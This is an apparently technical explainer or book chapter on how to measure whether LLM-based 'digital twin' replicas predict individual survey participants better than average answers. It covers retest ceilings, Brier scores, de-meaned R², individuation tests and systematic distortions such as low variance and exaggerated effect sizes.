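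Normalised scores can be badly misleading. The supplement lists the combined replica's normalised personality score as 1.00, which would mean that it predicts people's personality profiles as well as they do themselves. But the correlations behind that score are 0.86 and 0.95, whose ratio is about 0.91. The researchers probably averaged each participant's ratio instead. If a participant's two profiles correlate at only 0.3 and the replica's prediction correlates at 0.6, that participant contributes a ratio of 2, so a few inconsistent people can raise the average a lot. The researchers don't normalise average errors, because some participants repeated their answers perfectly and this would mean dividing by zero.

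### The same calculation on Twin-2K-500

Columbia's Twin-2K-500 dataset has its own retest, the 88 questions on judgement and prices that participants answered twice. Toubia and colleagues count a yes-or-no answer as right or wrong, but they give partial credit on numerical scales:

accuracy = 1 − |predicted answer − real answer| / range of possible answers

If someone answers 3 on a seven-point scale and the replica predicts 5, the prediction is off by two of six possible steps and scores 67%. The researchers averaged the scores within each of 17 tasks and then across the tasks. People scored 81.7% against their own earlier answers, and replicas running on GPT-4.1-mini scored 71.7%, which is just under 88% of the human score. The researchers called this promising.

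However, partial credit makes high scores easy to get. Somebody who always answers 4 on a seven-point scale never scores below 50%. Random guessing scored 59.2% in the Columbia test, so its normalised accuracy is 72%.

Toubia and colleagues compared their replicas with random guessing but not with the average answer. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) made that comparison in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. They reconstructed the Columbia scoring and got slightly different figures, 72.65% for the replicas and 81.63% for the retest. Predicting that each participant would give the average of the other participants' answers to the same question scored 75.56%. The replicas therefore reach 89.0% of retest accuracy, and the average answer reaches 92.6%.

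On this test the replicas did worse than a method that ignores the person. On a scale where the average answer scores 0% and the person's retest scores 100%, they score about −48%. Better prompting seems unlikely to have changed this, since Toubia and colleagues tried eleven combinations of model, format and instructions, and all scored between 67.9% and 71.9%.

Stanford's replicas beat their baseline and Columbia's didn't, partly because Columbia used GPT-4.1-mini, which is much weaker than Stanford's Opus 5.5. But Stanford's older GPT-4o replicas, given interviews, also beat the common answer, by 65.6% to 59.3%. The questions probably matter more than the model. A person's life story or opinions can help predict their other opinions, but a personality test gives little indication of whether they will buy a particular product at a particular price. The scoring also differs, and partial credit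 favours predictions in the middle of the scale, while exact matching does not. The published figures don't show how much each of these differences contributes.

Both versions of the Columbia result are correct. The replicas reach 89% of retest accuracy, which may be enough for a user who only needs answers that are seldom far off. But that figure can't support the claim that the replicas capture what distinguishes each individual. Testing that claim requires removing the average from both sides and looking at what remains, as Ahn and colleagues go on to do.

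### Why retest agreement is not a ceiling

A replica could score higher than retest agreement, even if people match only 79.5% of their own answers. A person's second answer also varies by chance, so it isn't the best possible prediction of the first.

Take a man whom pollsters ask whether he trusts his local newspaper. He leans towards yes, and on any given day he says yes with a probability of 88% and no with a probability of 12%. If his two answers are independent of each other, he agrees with himself when he says yes twice or no twice:

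0.88² + 0.12² = 0.774 + 0.014 = 0.789

So his retest agreement is 79%. But a replica that always predicts yes is right 88% of the time, which gives it a normalised accuracy of 0.88 / 0.789, or about 112%, even though it has no information about him that he lacks. It scores higher than his own second answers because those are occasionally no.

The same holds for any number of answer options. If a person picks option i with probability pᵢ, retest agreement is the sum of the squares, Σpᵢ², while always predicting the favourite option is right with probability max pᵢ. The sum of squares can't exceed the largest probability, because Σpᵢ² ≤ max pᵢ × Σpᵢ = max pᵢ. It is also true that (max pᵢ)² ≤ Σpᵢ², since the favourite's square is one of the terms in the sum. Putting the two together gives a range for the best achievable accuracy:

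retest agreement ≤ best achievable accuracy ≤ √(retest agreement)

For the GSS, where retest agreement is 79.5%, the real ceiling on a replica's accuracy is between 79.5% and 89.2%, assuming that people's leanings stay the same for two weeks and that they don't just remember their earlier answers. Its position in that range depends on how the inconsistency is spread across questions. If people were completely firm on 59% of the questions and chose at random between two options on the rest, they would agree with themselves 79.5% of the time, and no replica could do better than that. If they leaned firmly but not absolutely one way on every question, like the newspaper reader, the ceiling would be close to the top of the range. Two rounds of answers aren't enough to show which case is nearer the truth, though a third and fourth would help.

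The combined replica's 72.8% is therefore between 82% and 92% of the highest possible score. The usual way of normalising gives the upper figure, 92%.

Spearman's correction is a long-established way to adjust correlations for this problem. It divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two sides' reliabilities. A side's reliability is the correlation between its answers the first time and its answers on a repeat. Park and colleagues apply the correction to GSS questions with ordered answers, such as "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The combined replica's answers correlate with people's at 0.64. People's own retest correlation is 0.76 and the replica's is about 0.98, so the corrected value is 0.64 / √(0.76 × 0.98), or 0.74. This estimates how well the replica would track people's steady leanings without random variation on either side, with 1 being perfect.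 On yes-or-no questions the corrected value is 0.82. People's inconsistency therefore explains some of the replicas' shortfall, but much of the shortfall comes from getting people's steady leanings wrong, and more careful measurement would not remove it.

### Replicas hardly ever change their answers

The 0.98 in that calculation comes from a separate test. The Stanford team ran the replicas of 200 participants a second time, with identical settings and no memory of the first run. The interview replicas gave the same answer both times to 96% of GSS questions, whereas the 200 people did so for 80%. On the 44 personality statements, the figures were 92% and 58%.

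This steadiness shows only that the model picks the same option each time it reads the same record, which it could also do when the record contains nothing on the topic and the answer is a generic guess. Suppose a woman is torn about whether the government spends too much on welfare, and would say yes on 55 days out of 100. Her replica will probably say yes every time. Somebody who asks it ten times to find out how sure she is will get ten identical answers and may well conclude, wrongly, that she has a firm view.

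Making the replica's answers more variable would lower its score. A replica of the newspaper reader that copied his habits perfectly, saying yes at random 88% of the time and no the other 12%, would be a more faithful imitation than one that always says yes. But it would match his answers only 79% of the time, while the one that always says yes would match them 88% of the time. Developing replicas to maximise accuracy will therefore produce ones that express no doubt.

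The alternative is to ask the replica for a probability instead of an answer. Park and colleagues did this for 200 participants and marked the results with the Brier score, a standard measure for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question it can be written as:

Brier score = (stated probability of yes − outcome)²

The Brier score counts a yes as 1 and a no as 0, and lower scores are better. A replica that gives the torn woman a 100% chance of saying yes will average 0.45 over many askings, while one that gives her 55% will average about 0.25. If they had to name a single answer, both would be right 55% of the time, so their accuracy would be the same, but the replica that reports her indecision gets a clearly better Brier score.

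Suppose 80 of the questions in the garden-centre test from the previous section are offers that Ruth can accept or refuse. She gives the same reply both times to 68 of them, and in the first sitting she accepts 52. Her replica matches 58 of her first replies, so its normalised accuracy is 58/68, or 85%, the same as the old Stanford headline figure. But a program that accepts every offer would match 52, so the replica has closed only 6/16, or 38%, of the gap between that program and Ruth's own consistency. With 80 questions, a lead of six could easily be luck.

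Ruth changed her mind on 12 of the 80 offers, but her replica most likely gave the same reply to each one every time. If she wants it to answer suppliers for her, the builder should check whether the probabilities it states for those 12 are closer to 50% than those for the other 68. If they aren't, the replica can't use them to identify which offers to refer back to her.

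## Testing whether a replica knows the person or only the average

Anna and Beth have similar jobs and backgrounds. On a scale from 1 to 7, each rates how strongly she feels that her life is out of her control. Anna answers 2 and Beth answers 4. One method of building replicas predicts 3 for both women, and another predicts 3 for Anna and 5 for Beth. Every prediction is off by one point, so the two methods have the same average error. But only the second method correctly predicts that Beth feels less in control than Anna.

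The numbers come from *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*, in which the Columbia group tested replicas built from Twin-2K-500 on a large set of further questions. To tell such methods apart, the researchers calculated a correlation across people for each question, which measures whether the people who give higher answers also have replicas that give higher answers. Predicting 3 and 5 scores a perfect 1. Predicting 3 for everybody doesn't distinguish between people, and the researchers count that as 0.

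A high correlation across questions is much easier to achieve. Suppose people rate how much they would enjoy a day at the beach, a long train journey and a visit to the dentist, and the average ratings are 6, 4 and 2. Lena answers 6, 5 and 2. Predictions that repeat the averages correlate at 0.96 with her answers, although they contain no information about her. They miss her liking for trains, which is the only way she differs from the average. Ahn and colleagues made this comparison on Columbia's data for 1,567 participants. Across questions, replicas' answers correlated with their source person's at 0.35 on average, while the mean of everyone else's answers correlated at 0.42.

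### Nineteen studies of the same people

Twenty-three researchers designed a "mega-study" made up of 19 studies in their own fields, on subjects such as luxury goods, privacy, news, fairness and job applications. They registered their measures publicly in advance and invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how likely someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Much of the material was new, so the results for it could not have been in a model's training data.

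Each replica ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, and received its person's full record of about 500 answers. The researchers scored accuracy with the partial-credit formula that Toubia and colleagues used, in which an answer one step off on a seven-point scale gets 83% of the credit.

| What the replica received | Average accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
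| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Adding hundreds of answers to the demographic facts raised accuracy by only 0.002, which is indistinguishable from no improvement, but it raised the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197. Replicas without personal information had a correlation of 0.080 because participants in the same study sometimes saw different versions of a question, and the model responded to the wording. That part of the correlation doesn't measure how well a replica matches a particular person.

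An average correlation of 0.2 is low, and the researchers compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. It was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, so the records clearly helped, but it is too weak to guide the choice of an individual's medical treatment or job. The correlation also varied a lot between outcomes. On the question about lack of control, it rose from 0.105 with demographics to 0.555 with the full record. Accuracy on the same question went from 0.892 to 0.907, so someone looking only at accuracy would have missed the improvement.

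The replicas were not especially accurate about the average either. For a typical outcome, their mean answer was 0.35 standard deviations away from the participants' mean. The researchers calculated that a random sample of about ten people would give a similarly accurate estimate.

### Closer to the person or to a generic answer

Adding a person's record to a replica should move its answers away from the model's generic answers and towards that person's. The Columbia group tested this by putting all answers on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, the full-record replicas' answers were 0.252 away from the real people's but only 0.175 away from those of a replica with no personal information. The researchers call this insufficient individuation.

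The test for stereotyping compares replicas given a person's full record with replicas given only demographics. The distance between the two was just 0.132, so the replica of Anna gives answers closer to what the model would say for any woman of her age, education, income and politics than to what Anna says.

Both tests are somewhat harsh on the replicas. People don't repeat their own answers exactly, and on the original Twin-2K-500 retest their answers differed by about 18% of the scale on average. Even an excellent replica would therefore differ somewhat from its source person, while two replicas running on the same model share that model's tendencies and have little random variation to separate them. The mega-study asked each question only once, so it can't show how much participants' own answers would have varied. This problem doesn't affect the accuracy scores, because full-record and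 demographic replicas were compared with the same inconsistent people and did equally well.

A version of the individuation test works for a single person, unlike a correlation across people. Ruth, the garden-centre owner, has accepted or refused 80 supplier offers in her test. The builder could give the same offers to a second replica that is told only that it is the "owner of a garden centre". Suppose this generic owner and Ruth disagree on 30 of the offers. Those 30 are the informative ones, because a replica can match Ruth on the other 50 by being generic. If her own replica matches her on 22 of the 30, her record has helped it predict her choices. If it matches her on only 9, it mostly answers as the generic owner would.

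### Dividing an answer into its parts

Most research on replicas has not checked whether they predict a person better than the average answer would. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 empirical papers that favour using language models in place of human participants. Only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers over several questions, and none of the six reported how well the average answer would have done. One of the six was the 2024 version of the Stanford paper, but the 2026 version does report a common-answer baseline.

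Their own method starts by removing the average. Suppose Omar rates his support for a congestion charge at 70 out of 100, and the average rating is 40. His deviation is 30. If Omar answered the question many times he would average 62, so 22 points of the deviation are stable signal and 8 are noise. Omar also tends to answer 5 points higher than other people whatever the question. That is his person signal. The remaining 17 points are particular to him and the congestion charge, and Ahn and colleagues call this part the person-by-item signal:

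answer = average + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

70 = 40 + 5 + 17 + 8

No survey can ask Omar the same thing many times without annoying him, but asking a lot of people twice is enough to estimate how large each part is overall. If the noise on the two occasions is unrelated, the two deviations have only the stable signal in common, and the correlation between them equals the stable share of the variance:

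correlation between deviations = stable variance / (stable variance + noise variance)

In Twin-2K-500, participants answered 49 suitable questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. Their deviations on the two occasions correlated at 0.612, so 61.2% of the variance in deviations is stable signal and 38.8% is noise. Because each person answered many questions, the stable signal can be divided further, into 6.4 percentage points of person signal and 54.8 of person-by-item signal.

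A general portrait of someone is therefore unlikely to be enough. Knowing that Omar is agreeable and tends to choose high numbers captures about a tenth of what is stable and distinctive in his answers. The rest varies from question to question. A person may like jazz and dislike coriander much more than most people do, for example, and a personality test is unlikely to reveal either.

### How much of the signal replicas recover

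To score replicas on deviations, Ahn and colleagues subtract the average human answer to each question from both the person's answer and the replica's prediction. They then correlate the two sets of deviations over all people and questions, and square the result:

de-meaned R² = (correlation between real and predicted deviations)²

A replica that predicts the average for everybody now gets no credit. But the measure does not penalize errors of scale, so a replica that predicted every deviation from the average at half its true size would still score 100%.

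The Columbia replicas scored 5.28% on the Twin-2K-500 questions and at best 4.44% on the mega-study. No predictor could score above 61.2% on Twin-2K-500, because noise can't be predicted, so the replicas reached about 9% of that maximum. On the same measure, predicting a person's answer from their own earlier answer scores 0.612², or 37%.

The replicas recovered 32% of the person signal but only 10% of the much larger person-by-item signal. People's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 88% and 58%, respectively. Those figures are below 100% because the earlier answers also contain noise. Since earlier answers did predict people's responses to particular questions, the replicas' 10% can't be explained by those responses being just whims.

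The replicas contain a small but real amount of information specific to the people they represent. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the mega-study replicas to other participants, the score fell from 4.44% to almost zero in each of 10,000 attempts.

The average answer beat the replicas in all four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, by between 1.1 and 2.9 points out of 100. Besides the two from Columbia, these were a 2016 American election survey and a collection of 210 social science experiments. The replicas did worse even though their predictions contain some information about the person and the average contains none.

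They can if they differ from one another too much. Let r be the correlation across people on a question, and s the spread of the replicas' answers divided by the spread of the people's answers. Even if the replicas get the average exactly right, their squared error, relative to the error from predicting the average for everyone, is:

relative error = 1 + s² − 2rs

This is below 1 only when s is less than 2r. In the best mega-study configuration, r averaged 0.23 and the typical s was 0.63, which gives 1 + 0.40 − 0.29, or about 1.11. These replicas vary less than people do, as nearly every study of them finds, but still too much to beat the average with such a low correlation. Pulling all their predictions towards the average until s equalled r would reduce the relative error to 1 − 0.23², or about 0.95. That would be only slightly better than the average, and it would make the replicas even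 more alike, so a builder who wants accurate guesses about individuals needs different replicas from one who wants a lifelike crowd.

### Richer records, other models and training

Ahn and colleagues calculated de-meaned R² for dozens of configurations that the Columbia group had released.

| Basis of the prediction | Mega-study | Twin-2K-500 |
|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 0.10% | not tested |
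| Demographics | 2.19% | not tested |
| Summary of the record | 2.50% | not tested |
| Full record | 4.44% | 5.28% |
| Full record, other models | 2.19–3.44% | 4.74–6.21% |
| Full record, fine-tuned model | 2.31% | 0.89% |
| Ridge regression on the record | 9.00% | 15.35% |

Using the full record instead of demographics alone doubles the mega-study score, a gain that plain accuracy did not show. But the resulting 4.44% is still very low for a record that took people more than two hours to produce.

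Changing the model made no consistent difference. None of the other models in the mega-study (GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro) matched GPT-4.1's best score. But GPT-4.1's score falls from 4.44% to 3.05% at its default setting, which adds some randomness to its answers, so the ranking of the models means little. The Columbia group also tried Centaur, a model trained specifically on human behaviour in experiments. Given a summary of the record, it scored 0.20%, against 0.18% for a Llama model without that training.

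Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier answers made its replicas more varied but no more like the particular people they stood for. The spread of its predictions rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%, so the population of replicas looked more realistic. But its recovery of the person-by-item signal fell from 4.31 percentage points of the variance to 1.71.

Ridge regression is a standard statistical method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of other numbers while keeping the weights small. For each question, Ahn and colleagues trained a regression on some participants' answers, then used it to predict the remaining participants' answers from their records. The regression had a large advantage because the language model was not given anyone's answer to the question. Still, the regression's score of 15.35% on Twin-2K-500 is a quarter of the highest possible score, so the records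 contained at least that much information. The language model extracted about a third as much. Part of the problem must therefore be that, without examples, a model fails to identify which of 500 recorded answers are relevant to a question, and how strongly.

### The opposite result from Stanford

Park and colleagues repeated Columbia's individuation test in 2026 on 200 of their own participants, counting exact matches rather than distances. Replicas that received only demographics failed, as Columbia's had, matching a generic replica on 75% of questions and their source person on 61%. Replicas that received both the interview and survey answers passed, matching the generic replica on 64% of questions and the person on 73%. The participants matched their own earlier answers on 80%.

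The improvement on stereotyping was smaller. The combined replicas agreed with their source person more often than with a demographic prediction, but by only 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 1.1 to 6.1). Replicas built from a participant's short self-description agreed with the demographic prediction more often than with the person, by 15.6 points.

Stanford fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' records and answers. It reached 75.2% on the GSS, about six points more than without the fine-tuning. The same procedure with demographics in place of full records reached only 62.2%, so the gain came from learning how full records relate to answers, not merely which answers are popular.

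The Stanford replicas beat the common answer. When a score counts exact matches, no method that ignores the person can do that, so even without a special test we can infer that the replicas must be using information about individuals. A replica can also lose to the average and still contain personal information. Columbia's replicas lost, but the reassignment test shows that they contained a little.

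Columbia's replicas recover a tenth of what makes people's answers distinctive, while Stanford's close two-thirds of the gap between the common answer and people's own consistency. These fractions measure different things, but the two groups' results still differ when the measures are more alike. On each of the Big Five personality traits, Stanford's interview replicas correlated with their source people across the sample, at an average of 0.56, nearly three times Columbia's 0.197. Trait scores contain less noise than single questions because they average several answers, which accounts for some of the difference but probably not most of it.

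### Is it the questions?

The most likely explanation is that Stanford's questions were closer in subject to its records of participants. A replica that has a participant's views on abortion, church and welfare has a good basis for predicting her view of premarital sex. Columbia gave its replicas personality scores and logic puzzles, then asked them to predict whether the person would share a particular article.

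Ahn and colleagues separately analyzed ten Twin-2K-500 questions about which policies participants supported. On these, the replicas recovered 13.4 of the 55.7 points of person-by-item signal, or about a quarter, but on 29 questions outside that policy task they recovered only 0.4 of 49.7 points. The overall figure of one-tenth is an average of moderate success and almost complete failure. People's earlier answers recovered 25.6 points on those 29 questions, so the replicas could have recovered much more.

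Predictions by GPT-3, a much older model, were similarly uneven in the election survey. They explained 21% of the variation between people in ideology and 19% in party, but 0.05% in patriotism. In the mega-study, correlations were higher for questions about cognitive skills and personality, which the Columbia records cover at length. They were lower for political questions, about which the records contain little beyond party and ideology. Policy questions were an exception, because the replicas did best on them despite having the same limited political information. Perhaps party and ideology are good predictors of support for a policy but not of reactions to, say, someone who donates to both parties.

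The best evidence comes from Stanford's own replicas. On the money games, which resembled neither the interview nor the surveys, they did no better than predicting the average choice. The people, replicas and model were the same as in Stanford's other tests, so changing only the kind of question was enough to produce a result similar to Columbia's.

Fine-tuned models did better on the games, with an average error of 0.24 against 0.28 for predicting the mean, but they gave nearly everyone the same answer. They apparently improved by finding a better single answer than the mean. This is possible because the median gives the smallest average error when everyone gets the same prediction.

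The Stanford interviews stated the answer to about one GSS question in ten, and stated or implied it for about four in ten, so retrieving stated answers can't explain the whole result. If the most common answer is right on 59% of those questions too, perfect retrieval would add 0.10 × 41, or about 4 percentage points. The interview replicas beat the most common answer by 10 points, so the remaining 6 must come from inference.

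But those four in ten questions could account for the replicas' whole advantage. If they did, the replicas would be right on about 84% of them and would give the common answer on the rest. The true division is surely less neat, but an interview replica could get the published score without capturing anything distinctive about a person on six questions out of ten.

### A record of the same kind of answer

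The record is closest to what the model must predict when it consists of the person's earlier answers to nearly the same question. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used such a record to predict how smokers would rate messages meant to help people quit. In its data, 301 smokers aged 18 to 30 had each rated ten messages drawn at random from a pool of 124. The models were given a smoker's profile and ratings of seven messages, and predicted that smoker's ratings of the other three.

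The best predictions matched the smoker's exact rating on a five-point scale 49% of the time for a message's content, 45% for its help with cravings and 49% for its help with quitting. Models that were not given the smoker's own earlier ratings reached 39% at most. Two standard statistical methods, which learned from all the smokers' earlier ratings but predicted using only facts about each smoker, reached 38%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.30 for the best predictions about quitting.

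A gain of ten percentage points from seven short answers is good. But the earlier ratings reflect both how generous a smoker is with ratings and which sort of message suits him. A man who has called seven messages "very good" will probably say the same of the eighth, whatever its content. Ahn and colleagues call this general tendency person signal. An app choosing a message for him needs the person-by-item signal, which shows which messages suit him, because knowing that he likes everything doesn't help it choose. None of Han and colleagues' comparison methods received a smoker's own rating history when predicting his next ratings, so the replicas' advantage could come largely from knowing how generous he is. A fairer comparison would predict each smoker's own most frequent rating for all three remaining messages, and would take an afternoon with the published data.

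### The other explanations

The choice of model may explain part of the disagreement. Stanford used Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than any model Columbia tested. But Stanford's earlier GPT-4o replicas also beat the common answer, as did the small, untuned Qwen model. In Columbia's tests, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better than GPT-4.1. The model is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, though Opus 5.5 could still do better on the mega-study.

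Partial credit makes Columbia's accuracy figures hard to interpret, but the choice of score explains less than one might expect. Stanford's exact-match version of the individuation test still showed that the demographic replicas gave generic answers, so some replicas do fail the test.

The Columbia group also pointed out that the interview transcripts behind the first Stanford paper are private, so outsiders cannot judge how far the interviews had already covered the test questions. Park and colleagues have since removed the overlapping questions, but readers still have to take their word about what people said in the interviews. The private transcripts don't explain the disagreement, however, because replicas built from survey answers alone did practically as well as the interview replicas.

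The two results on fine-tuning are mostly about different tasks. Stanford trained its model on the same questions it would later answer and tested it on new people. In the mega-study, the fine-tuned model was tested on new questions. In a third case, Akaash Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 170 social science experiments and held back 40. When Ahn and colleagues scored it, de-meaned R² was 7.57% on the experiments used in training and 0.73% on the 40 held back. An untuned GPT-4o-mini scored 1.77% on those 40, so the training had helped only where the model had already seen people's answers.

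In one exception, Toubia and colleagues at Columbia fine-tuned a small model on the records of 500 Twin-2K-500 participants and tested it on the rest. The procedure sounds like Stanford's, but recovery of the person-by-item signal fell from 5.67 points to 0.52. Ridge regression did well with the same records, so they did contain the information. The researchers describe the training as light and don't report its details, so bad tuning is a plausible cause, but nobody has shown that it was.

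### An analysis that would settle it

The most useful next step is to apply the decomposition of Ahn and colleagues to the Stanford replicas. Park and colleagues asked the same questions twice, as the method requires. Academic researchers can apply to them for participants' survey answers and every replica's answers, so the analysis could be done without the private transcripts. An analyst would take the GSS questions with ordered answers, subtract each question's average, estimate how much of the remaining variation is stable, and calculate how much of the person-by-item signal each kind of replica recovers.

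The analyst should then divide the questions by how much information the record contains about them. For 200 participants, the Stanford team already has a label for every question showing whether the participant stated the answer in the interview, implied it or gave no basis for it. If closeness is the explanation, recovery should be high for stated and implied answers and fall towards Columbia's level for the rest. If the replicas recover, say, a third of the signal even where the interview gives no basis for the answer, then the interviews contain information about people that Columbia's questionnaires do not, and the case for replicas becomes much stronger.

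That analysis doesn't test the model, but a second one would. The mega-study's data and code are public, so anyone can run Opus 5.5 on the same records and the same 164 outcomes. If the correlation stayed near 0.2, the cause would be the questions and the records. If it rose to 0.4 or 0.5, most of Columbia's pessimism would apply only to the models of 2025.

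## Finding the systematic errors

A thousand replicas can each be slightly wrong about their source person and still give a good estimate of the average, as long as their mistakes point in different directions. A distortion is a mistake that points the same way in many replicas, so adding more replicas doesn't remove it. It rarely shows in individual answers, which look sensible. To find it, a researcher needs real people's answers to the same questions. The researcher should preferably also test a second set of replicas that receive only demographics, to see how much the record has helped.

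Park and colleagues took eight measures of distortion from earlier research and calculated them for their own participants and replicas.

| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey answers | Same record, fine-tuned model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in average answers (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Spread of answers, relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 1 |
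| Distance between distributions (answer steps) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Variation along a single dimension | 43% | 24% | 21% | 14% |
| Correlation of attitudes with ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Excess rationality in money games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.013 |

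They then calculated the share of the gap closed, this time between the demographic replicas and the people. With the full record, the share for experimental effects is (8.2 − 4.9) / (8.2 − 1), or 46%. Across the eight measures, interview and survey answers together close a median of 53.5% of the gap, and fine-tuning closes 69.3%. The interview or the survey answers alone close about 40%. The richer record doesn't eliminate any of the distortions, and it doesn't shrink the one in the money games at all. Fine-tuning doesn't eliminate them either, even though its score on experimental effects looks perfect. Because the demographic replicas are a low starting point, the remaining distortion is a better guide to whether to use replicas than the share removed.

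### Averages and variety

The error in averages is the difference between the replicas' average answer and the people's, divided by the standard deviation of the people's answers. Park and colleagues ignore its direction and average it over questions. With the full record, this error halves to 0.16. When the same people answered again two weeks later, their averages had moved by only 0.03, so people changing their minds explains little of the remaining error. In the Columbia mega-study, the replicas' average differed significantly from the people's on 105 of 164 outcomes, according to *Digital twins are funhouse mirrors*.

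Replicas can match people's average answer even when their individual answers are wrong. If half the people answer 1 on a five-point scale, half answer 5, and every replica answers 3, both averages are 3. The distance between the two distributions reveals this error. It is how far, on average, the replicas' answers would have to move to reproduce the people's, which is two points in this example.

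Too little variety is the most common distortion. In the mega-study, the replicas' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. This can happen even when every replica makes a reasonable guess. If 100 people with similar records each have a 70% chance of supporting a new bypass, about 30 of them will oppose it. But if each replica gives its person's most likely answer, all 100 replicas will support it. A richer record helps when it contains something that separates the 30 from the rest. The choice of model also matters. The older GPT-4o showed little loss of variety even with demographics alone, so a builder who changes models has to measure variety again.

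Anyone with real answers from part of the sample can try to correct the replicas afterwards. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested two such corrections on personality questionnaires. Forcing the replicas' answers into the same distribution as the real answers made them correlate less well with the answers of the people they represented. A regression that corrected each question's typical error worked better, removing nearly all the difference in average trait scores but hardly improving the correlations on single questions. A polling firm could use it to correct an average, but would first have to survey some people. Raising the model's randomness setting widens the spread of answers, but Zhang and Ma note that nobody has tested whether the extra variety reflects real differences between people or noise.

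Replicas' writing is too uniform as well. Zhang and Ma compared short texts by people and their replicas in English and Chinese. The human texts varied more in length and had more references to specific people, places and dates, while the replicas nearly always used a wider vocabulary. In English, richer records brought the replicas' content closer to the people's, but these differences in style remained.

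### Opinions that fit together too well

Real people hold odd combinations of views. A man may want lower taxes, stricter gun laws and prayer in schools. A model given little information about him beyond his party and ideology will tend to infer all three views from those, so its replicas will be more consistently partisan than the people they represent.

Three of the Stanford measures detect this. The first is the average strength of the correlation, across people, between the answers to each pair of questions. The second finds the single combination of questions that accounts for the most variation in the answers. That combination accounts for 14% of the variation among people and 43% among demographic replicas. The third correlates each attitude with people's position on the liberal-conservative scale. Replicas built from interview and survey answers close at least 60% of the gap between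 demographic replicas and people on all three measures, but a researcher who used them to study polarisation would still overestimate it.

Some of the excess arises because people answer less consistently than the replicas do, which weakens the correlations between their answers. A rough version of Spearman's correction for this inconsistency raises people's average correlation between questions from 0.12 to about 0.16, still below the full-record replicas' 0.21.

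These measures can also improve for bad reasons. Of all the prompted replicas, those built from participants' short self-descriptions had the weakest correlations between questions, but they were also the least accurate, and their answers had only 56% of the human spread. Park and colleagues attribute the weak correlations to noise. A builder should therefore check accuracy and spread before treating a realistic pattern of correlations as a success.

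### Experiments with exaggerated results

Researchers often want replicas to show whether a message or a policy would change people's behaviour. The usual measure is Cohen's d:

d = difference between the two conditions' averages / standard deviation within a condition

The Stanford participants and their replicas all took part in five published experiments. For the typical experiment, the effect size d was 8.2 times too large with demographic replicas and 4.9 times too large with full-record replicas. One experiment tested whether having power makes people less trusting. The effect among people was modest, with a d of 0.33. Demographic replicas exaggerated it so much that all 513 in one condition chose the same option, while only one of the 539 in the other did. With full-record replicas, d was 1.62.

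Replicas exaggerate effect sizes partly because their answers vary too little, which makes the denominator of the effect size too small. Park and colleagues estimate that this low variation accounts for about 37% of the exaggeration in full-record replicas and 54% in demographic ones. The rest comes from replicas reacting too strongly to the difference between the conditions.

If replicas exaggerate an effect, a study planned with them could be too small to detect it in people. The number of participants a study needs falls roughly with the square of the effect size, so a fivefold exaggeration makes the study about 25 times too small. In the experiment on power, a study would need 145 participants per condition to detect the effect found among people, but only 8 to detect the effect found among full-record replicas. A real study with 8 people per condition would almost certainly miss the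 effect.

Replicas may still be useful for choosing which of several ideas to test. Across the five experiments, the full-record replicas' effect sizes correlated with people's at 0.92, though with so few experiments the 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.99. In the experiment with no detectable effect among people, full-record replicas also showed none. Demographic replicas showed a significant effect, and survey replicas showed a significant effect in the opposite direction.

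The fine-tuned model's ratio of 1.0 is a median across five experiments. Its effect was twice the human size in one, zero in another, and close to right in the other three. It had also trained on other participants' responses to the same experiments, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do on a new experiment. A version fine-tuned on demographics alone erased most of the effects, for a median ratio of zero. By the gap calculation, this version still closes 86% of the gap, because zero is much closer to 1 than 8.2 is. Looking at each experiment separately is safer.

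### Replicas that know too much

A replica of someone who has a shaky grasp of bank charges should share that weakness. The mega-study included questions with correct answers, some about fees and surcharges, and the Columbia group found that replicas tended to show perfect knowledge. They were also more likely than people to show good intuition about numbers and to consider what the platform would recommend next when choosing what to watch online. The replicas differed from people in these ways even though the cognitive tests in their records had given the model plenty of evidence of what each person got wrong.

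People's choices also depend on irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a shop sells a cheap camera and a good one, then adds a third that costs as much as the good one but takes worse pictures. Hardly anyone buys the third camera, but more people now choose the good one. This is called the attraction effect. If the shop instead adds a very expensive camera, the good one gains buyers because it is now the middle option, which is called the compromise effect. The replicas showed neither effect, so a shop that used them to plan its range would not predict these changes in sales.

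The replicas did sometimes reproduce human weaknesses. People tend to keep whatever option is already selected for them. Replicas showed this default effect strongly in a classic version of the experiment but not at all in a new one. The Columbia group think the classic result probably leaked from the training data. Textbooks and articles describe famous experiments together with their results, so a model given a familiar scenario can reproduce the published outcome. A new scenario has no published outcome, so the model gives the sensible answer instead. A replica that passes a famous test may therefore be reproducing published results rather than predicting how the person would behave.

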